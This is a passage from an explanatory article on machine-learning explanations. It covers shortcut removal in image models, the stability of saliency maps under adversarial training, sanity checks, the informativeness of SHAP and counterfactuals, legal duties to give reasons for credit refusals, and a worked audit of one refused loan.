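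The method can also work without an expert's list. It trains one model, forbids the features with the largest gradients, and trains another, so an expert can choose between models that use different features. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already reached normal accuracy. *Right for Better Reasons* constrains influence functions instead of input gradients, on the grounds that gradients only approximate the model's decision boundary.

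### Learning from explanations with little data

An expert can also mark the features that justify a label. *Machine Learning from Explanations* tested this with small sets of images. Its method alternates between two steps. In the first, the network learns from the labels as usual. In the second, an extra layer learns to make the network's internal features for the whole image resemble those for a copy that shows only the marked region.

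In one task, the networks had to distinguish simple drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from cats, which have round ones. The table shows test accuracy with different training sets:

| Training images | Labels only | Penalty of Ross and colleagues | Marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, balanced | 59% | 61% | 75% |
| 500, balanced | 75% | 79% | 87% |
| 50, ratio 9:1 | 55% | 55% | 61% |
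| 1,000, ratio 9:1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 500, with a shortcut | 61% | 56% | 70% |

With balanced classes, training on 50 images with marked regions worked about as well as training on 500 with labels alone. The advantage was smaller when one class was rare, and it disappeared with 1,000 images. The shortcut was a small square whose position indicated the class during training. Marking the heads helped, but accuracy was still 17 points lower than without the squares, so the networks probably relied on the squares to some extent.

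With 50 balanced images, pairs of retrained models also agreed more often, making the same prediction for 93 percent of test images, compared with 56 percent for models trained on labels alone. Higher accuracy doesn't explain this, because two models that are 75 percent accurate and make independent errors would agree only 63 percent of the time. But the study didn't measure whether the models' attributions agreed.

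According to the study, one reason the penalty of Ross and colleagues rarely helped in these tests is that the gradients of the two loss terms can point in opposite directions, so they partly cancel and training stalls. The study also argues that removing a known shortcut from the data is simpler and more effective than penalizing it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small input changes chosen to cause errors. Each training step searches for the change, within a fixed size limit, that increases the loss most, then trains the model on the altered input. This should also make explanations more stable, because it reduces how sharply the model's output changes when the input changes slightly.

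Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that it did so by one measure but not by another. When they added random noise to images without changing the predicted class, the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary ones. But the maps did worse on relative output stability, which is roughly the relative change in the map divided by the change in the model's output scores. Lower values are better:

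| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: adversarial | Accuracy: with smoothing | Output stability: ordinary | Output stability: adversarial | Output stability: with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Smoothing blurs the network's internal feature maps after an early layer, which dampens sudden local changes. It made the explanation maps steadier under noise and recovered some of the lost output stability, but ordinary networks still had the best output stability on all three datasets.

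The worse values don't necessarily mean that the maps changed more. Suppose a map changes by 20 percent while the scores move by 0.10, a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 12 percent and 0.05, the map is steadier but the ratio rises to 2.4. Adversarial training is meant to make the scores move less, so we should expect the ratio to rise somewhat.

The loss of accuracy is a more serious drawback. In a survey, 65 graduate students rated their trust in the model's classification at an average of 2.0 out of 5 with the ordinary networks' maps and 3.1 with the smoothed networks' maps. Yet the smoothed networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on the two datasets used in the survey. Clearer maps can evidently increase people's trust in a model even when it is less accurate.

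Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add constraints on the explanation to adversarial training. One part of their loss penalizes changes in the Grad-CAM heatmap when an attack alters the image. Another pushes the heatmap towards a guide map, which by default is a grey copy of the photograph. This means people don't have to mark the objects, but it rewards attention to bright areas, which in a photograph of a wolf in the snow would be the snow.

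On eight image datasets, the method greatly improved accuracy under attack (from 39 to 98 percent on one) with little change in ordinary accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the adversarial part of the method. Without the guide map, accuracy under attack was about the same or somewhat higher on most datasets.

The guide map also did little to improve the explanations. The researchers measured how far the predicted probability fell when they removed the highlighted area and when they kept only that area. Adding the guide map improved the first measure on four of the eight datasets and the second on only two. Regions marked by people worked better. In one test, they raised accuracy from 47 to 57 percent on photographs from a different source. The only direct evidence that the heatmaps stay steady under attack is three example images.

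### Has the model stopped using the shortcut?

A model can satisfy a penalty on its gradients and still depend on the forbidden feature. Suppose an X-ray model adds the following amount to its score, where $t$ is 1 if the image has a hospital tag and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(t - 0.5)}}$$

Adding a tag raises the score by almost exactly 1, but the curve's slope is only 0.0009 at both $t$ = 0 and $t$ = 1. With $\lambda_1$ = 1,000, the penalty is below 0.001 for every X-ray, and a gradient map would barely show the tag. Training can produce such a function just because the function lowers the loss. Popoola and Sheppard describe a similar problem in audits for discrimination, where models discriminate although their LIME and SHAP explanations look fair.

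The X-ray study by Viviano and colleagues suggests that something like this can happen in practice. They tried several ways of training networks to ignore everything outside a marked region, which was a large circle for enlarged hearts and boxes around the affected areas for pneumonia. GradMask penalizes gradients outside the region. ActDiff penalizes differences between the network's internal activations for the full image and for a copy with the outside pixels shuffled. Overlap in the table is for gradient maps:

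| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, data with shortcut | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary, data without shortcut | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

For pneumonia, GradMask's maps matched the marked region as well as those of a network trained on data without the shortcut, but its AUC was no better than guessing. For enlarged hearts, both GradMask and ActDiff had better maps than that network but a much lower AUC. ActDiff improved AUC the most for pneumonia, but its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training.

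These results don't prove that the networks with good maps still used the shortcut. They may have stopped using it without learning to recognise the disease well. The shortcut could also lie inside the marked region, since X-rays from two hospitals may differ across the whole image. The experiments used small datasets and extreme correlations. In a simpler test with drawn shapes, networks with better maps also made better predictions.

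A second explanation method can help show whether an improvement is real. GradMask raised the overlap of the pneumonia gradient maps from 0.10 to 0.17, but it penalizes gradients directly. When the researchers instead covered parts of the image and recorded how the output changed, the overlap stayed at 0.08. For enlarged hearts, the overlap measured this way rose from 0.41 to 0.50, so the improvement was not limited to the gradient maps.

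The most direct test is still to add the tag to untagged X-rays and check whether the predictions change. The function above would fail this test. To check whether the model has also learned the disease, the hospital can calculate AUC separately for tagged and untagged patients. The tag can't help within either group, so a low AUC there means the model recognises the disease poorly. If AUC is high within the groups but low when tagged and untagged patients are mixed, the model still uses the tag.

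A hospital can easily add or remove a tag on an X-ray, but it can't change the direction from which the X-ray was taken. To test for a shortcut like direction, it needs images in which the shortcut's usual link with the disease is absent or reversed. Those images would also be valuable for training, so the hospital has to set some aside for testing before it retrains the model.

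## How can one tell whether an explanation is fit to use?

Whether an explanation is fit to use depends on what someone will do with it. An engineer looking for a bug can work with an explanation that would be too unreliable for a refusal letter, because she can test each suspicion on the model before acting on it. Four common uses have different requirements:

| Use | What the explanation must match | What it must be stable under |
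|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | The deployed model, on the cases where it fails | Reruns |
| Giving a person reasons | The model that made the decision | Reruns |
| Advising what to change | The model's response to the whole proposed change | Reruns, small shifts in the input, and retraining before the person reapplies |
| Learning about the world | A model that itself matches the world | Reruns, retraining, new samples of data and other types of model |

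The refused applicant from the first section shows why advice has to still work after the model is retrained. Cutting her debt ratio to 30 percent lowers her score to −0.02, just low enough for the loan. That advice is correct when she gets it, but if the bank retrains its model before she reapplies, and the constant rises from 0.22 to 0.25, her score is 0.01 and the bank refuses her again. Advising a cut to 25 percent, for a score of −0.17 under the original model, would have left some margin.

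### Checks that a stable explanation can fail

A method that ignores the model can still be perfectly stable, like the one in the first section that attributed every refusal to income. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks that catch such methods. The first replaces a neural network's learned weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in a single layer at a time while the others keep their learned weights. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should then change substantially.

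In the second check, researchers shuffle the training labels and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a heatmap of a CT scan stays the same after researchers retrain the network on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

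Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. This fits the false alarms described earlier, when guided backpropagation highlighted hospital tags that the model did not use.

For some other methods, the verdict depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of the object when the weights were random, but the rank correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies slopes by the difference between each pixel and a blank image, so black background pixels get zero whatever the weights are, and the outline of a digit remains visible. The method would therefore fail a comparison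 that ignores signs but pass one that includes them.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the original tests partly for ignoring signs. It also cites research in which the same method did well or badly depending on the model and the task. The paper accepts that a good explanation should depend on the model's weights, but argues that a method can fail the check for other reasons.

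The choice of similarity measure can also make an explanation wrongly appear to fail a randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised the weights of an image classifier that generates its own heatmaps. The old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests that little had changed. But the top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 10.9 percent, when chance would give 10 percent. Cosine similarity is often high when all the values are positive and similar in size. For example, the maps (5, 4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 4, 5) have a similarity of 0.99, although the strongest patch has moved from one end to the other.

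*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that reversed the sign of every correct attribution would pass, because its output would still change with the weights. The infidelity measure from the first section would detect that error.

### Conclusions about other cases

Even a correct explanation of one case may reveal nothing about similar cases. This matters for advice, which is a prediction of how the model would treat a slightly different applicant. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define when an explanation supports any conclusion of this kind. They start with a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ that represents what the user already knows about the model, for example that it is linear. Learning the prediction for applicant $x_0$, and then the explanation, narrows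 the class in two steps:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\mathcal{E}$ is the explanation. The explanation is informative if, for large enough random samples $S$ of other cases,

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

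where $\mathcal{F}|_S$ is the set of all output patterns that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce on the sample. In other words, the explanation must have some chance of ruling out a pattern that the prediction alone left open.

If the user knows that the model is linear, a gradient is as informative as possible. With one feature, the prediction leaves every line through a single point, and the slope picks out one of them. But if the user knows only that the model is smooth, the gradient rules out nothing. To see why, take the bank's linear score and add the following term, where $D$ is the debt ratio in percent:

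$$-0.05\,(D - 50)\,e^{-100(D-50)^2}$$

At the applicant's ratio of 50 percent, this changes the slope from +0.03 to −0.02, so a gradient explanation would imply that more debt lowers her risk. Yet the term changes no one's score by more than about 0.002, and its effect is practically zero for anyone whose ratio is more than a third of a point from 50. The slope at one point can thus take almost any value with almost no effect on other borrowers' scores. Limiting the slope's size doesn't solve this, since the slope stays small in the example.

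A limit on how fast the slope can change makes the gradient informative. If the slope can change by at most $\beta$ per percentage point, the effect of cutting the debt ratio by $t$ points is within $\beta t^2/2$ of what the gradient implies. For a 20-point cut, the original slope implies a fall of 0.60 in the score. The true fall is between 0.40 and 0.80 if $\beta$ = 0.001, and between 0 and 1.20 if $\beta$ = 0.003. The applicant needs a fall of 0.58, so even under the tighter limit, the cut might not get her the loan. Günther and colleagues likewise regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

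The closest case with the opposite decision is an informative counterfactual for any of the models studied, because everyone closer to the applicant must get the same decision as she did. In practice, programs search for a nearby case and can't guarantee that it is the closest. Without that guarantee, a counterfactual reveals the decision for only one other case, and a sufficiently complex model could give a different decision for a case right next to it.

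The bank can make this kind of counterfactual informative by also reporting its score and a limit on how fast the score changes. With a debt ratio of 25 percent, the applicant's score is −0.17. If the score can't rise by more than 0.03 per percentage point of debt ratio, she would get the loan with any ratio from 25 to about 30.6 percent.

The results for SHAP are similar. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with her. A decision tree of unlimited depth can give everyone else any outputs without changing those values. SHAP is uninformative even when the model is a sum of unlimited-depth trees that each use a single feature. For such a model, SHAP correctly gives the contribution of a 48-month loan to the score, but a 47-month loan could contribute a completely different amount.

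SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, but this may not help much in practice. A boosted model with 1,000 trees of three levels each is equivalent to a single tree with up to 3,000 levels. The proof for trees with $K$ levels uses samples of about $2^K$ cases, which for 3,000 levels is far more than any bank has. Collecting explanations of more applicants doesn't help either, since the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

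These worst-case results show that an explanation can't make conclusions about other cases certain. It may still make them likely, because training rarely produces a kink exactly where a given applicant is. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future research and accept explanations as a rough guide for debugging and exploring data. A bank that gives advice doesn't have to rely on such a guide, because it can run its own model on many versions of the changed application and see whether the approval holds.

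### Conclusions about the world

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers, mostly in business research, that used SHAP or LIME. In 42.5 percent of them, the researchers treated explanations of a model as evidence about the world, such as which smartphone features customers prefer. Among papers in leading journals, the share was 16.1 percent.

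To test how often this works, Wang and colleagues created 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. They varied the number of features, the correlations between them, and how many effects were curved or depended on other features. For each dataset, they trained several types of model, explained the best one, and compared the explanation with the true rule in two ways:

- The direction score is how often the explanation correctly indicates whether raising a feature would raise or lower the outcome.
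- The strength score is the rank correlation between the explanation's order of importance and the true order.

Both scores were high on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. On the worst datasets, however, SHAP's strength score and LIME's direction score fell to about 0.5, which for direction is close to guessing. Explanations were better for more accurate models, with SHAP's direction score rising by about 0.10 for every additional five points of accuracy. But accuracy alone did not guarantee a reliable explanation. In one dataset, ten models had accuracies within three points of each other, yet one feature ranked first in one and eleventh out of 20 in another.

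A researcher with real data can't compute these scores, because she doesn't know the true rule. She can check whether equally accurate models have similar explanations. Wang and colleagues measured this agreement among the ten best models for each dataset, then correlated it with the two scores:

| Type of agreement | SHAP: strength | SHAP: direction | LIME: strength | LIME: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
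| Explanations agree | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Predictions agree | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Agreement between explanations was a good guide to whether the order of importance was right, though a correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. The same agreement was a poor guide to whether a feature raises or lowers the output. One likely reason is that the researchers compared rankings of absolute values, which ignore sign. Comparing signs across models might work better. Agreement between predictions was almost no guide to whether the order was right.

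Agreement is probably a weaker guide on real data, which, unlike the simulated data, can contain biased labels or lack important causes. Strong disagreement is a good reason to distrust a ranking, but agreement does not establish that the ranking is correct.

Averaging SHAP values over the ten models improved the direction scores somewhat, but results were still very poor on some datasets. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses, then testing these with other methods. They cite Zhang and Luo (2023), who used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, and then estimated the effects with a method designed for causal questions.

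### What the law asks of stated reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to tell refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) states that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Under the circular, the lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The circular also states that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to validate the accuracy of those explanations.

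The bureau withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so the duty to give specific reasons remains. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the main changes concern discrimination enforcement, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the consumer law group NCLC. A trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), mentions a new circular from May 2026 with much the same message as the old one, but this is unconfirmed.

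In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that the organisation using the system must provide this explanation even when a person makes the final decision. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, says that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

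It is unclear whether a refused applicant can already use this right. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex postponed the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk, and most of the duties attached to them, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it depends on the postponed classification. The regulation also postponed the duty of a system's provider to give lenders the information they need for an explanation.

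Neither set of rules specifies a test of stability or fidelity, but the American rules require the reasons to match the model that made the decision. A lender whose explainer gives different reasons on each run therefore risks leaving out a principal reason.

### An audit of one refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a loan using boosted trees with twenty features. An auditor trains four more models that differ from the deployed one only in the random seed, and all five refuse the applicant. She then runs SHAP five times on each model with different background rows, as in the two-seed design of Hwang and colleagues. The table shows how many runs put each feature in the top three:

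| Feature | Deployed model | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 24 |
| Loan duration | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Savings | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The totals for loan duration and savings don't show that the two vary for different reasons. To separate the causes, let $p_m$ be the share of runs on model $m$ in which a feature makes the top three, and $\bar p$ the share over all 25 runs. Then

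$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{5}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)$$

where the first sum measures variation between models and the second measures variation between reruns on the same model. For loan duration, the total is 0.24 and all of it is between models. For savings, only 0.006 of the total of 0.230 is between models, so about 97 percent of the variation comes from the explainer.

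The bank may report income as a reason for the refusal if the explanation passes two further checks. The counts don't show whether income raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the auditor should confirm that it raised the predicted risk in the deployed model. She should also increase the applicant's income in steps and check that the model's output falls roughly as the explanation implies.

The 24 runs are weaker evidence about future models than they seem, because they come from only five models. If a feature is important in all five, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of retrained models in which it is important runs from 48 to 100 percent. If it were important in all of twenty models, the lower limit would be 83 percent. The auditor should also train some models on other samples of borrowers, because changing the seed doesn't show how much the result depends on these records.

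Loan duration was in the top three in every run on the deployed model, so the bank may give it as a reason for this decision, subject to the same checks. If model 3 had made the decision, duration would not belong in the letter. The bank should not claim that duration is generally important to its models, because the interval for three out of five models extends from 15 to 95 percent.

Before advising the applicant to ask for a shorter loan, the bank should test whether one would reverse the refusal under all five models. The auditor should also check which features replace duration in models 3 and 5. If the loan amount replaces it, the bank could combine the two into one reason, provided that reason is still specific enough for the law.

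The bank can't yet decide whether to report savings. It shouldn't list a reason that appears in only two of five runs on the deployed model, but it can't omit savings if it is a principal reason. The auditor needs to rerun SHAP on the deployed model, rather than train more models, and use many more background rows until savings ranks clearly above or below the other candidates for third place. If the candidates remain practically tied, the bank can list them all, since the law doesn't require exactly three reasons.

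As with the recording errors discussed earlier, the 25 runs cannot reveal a mistake that all five models learned from the same records. To find such a mistake, the auditor would have to compare a sample of the records with the original applications.
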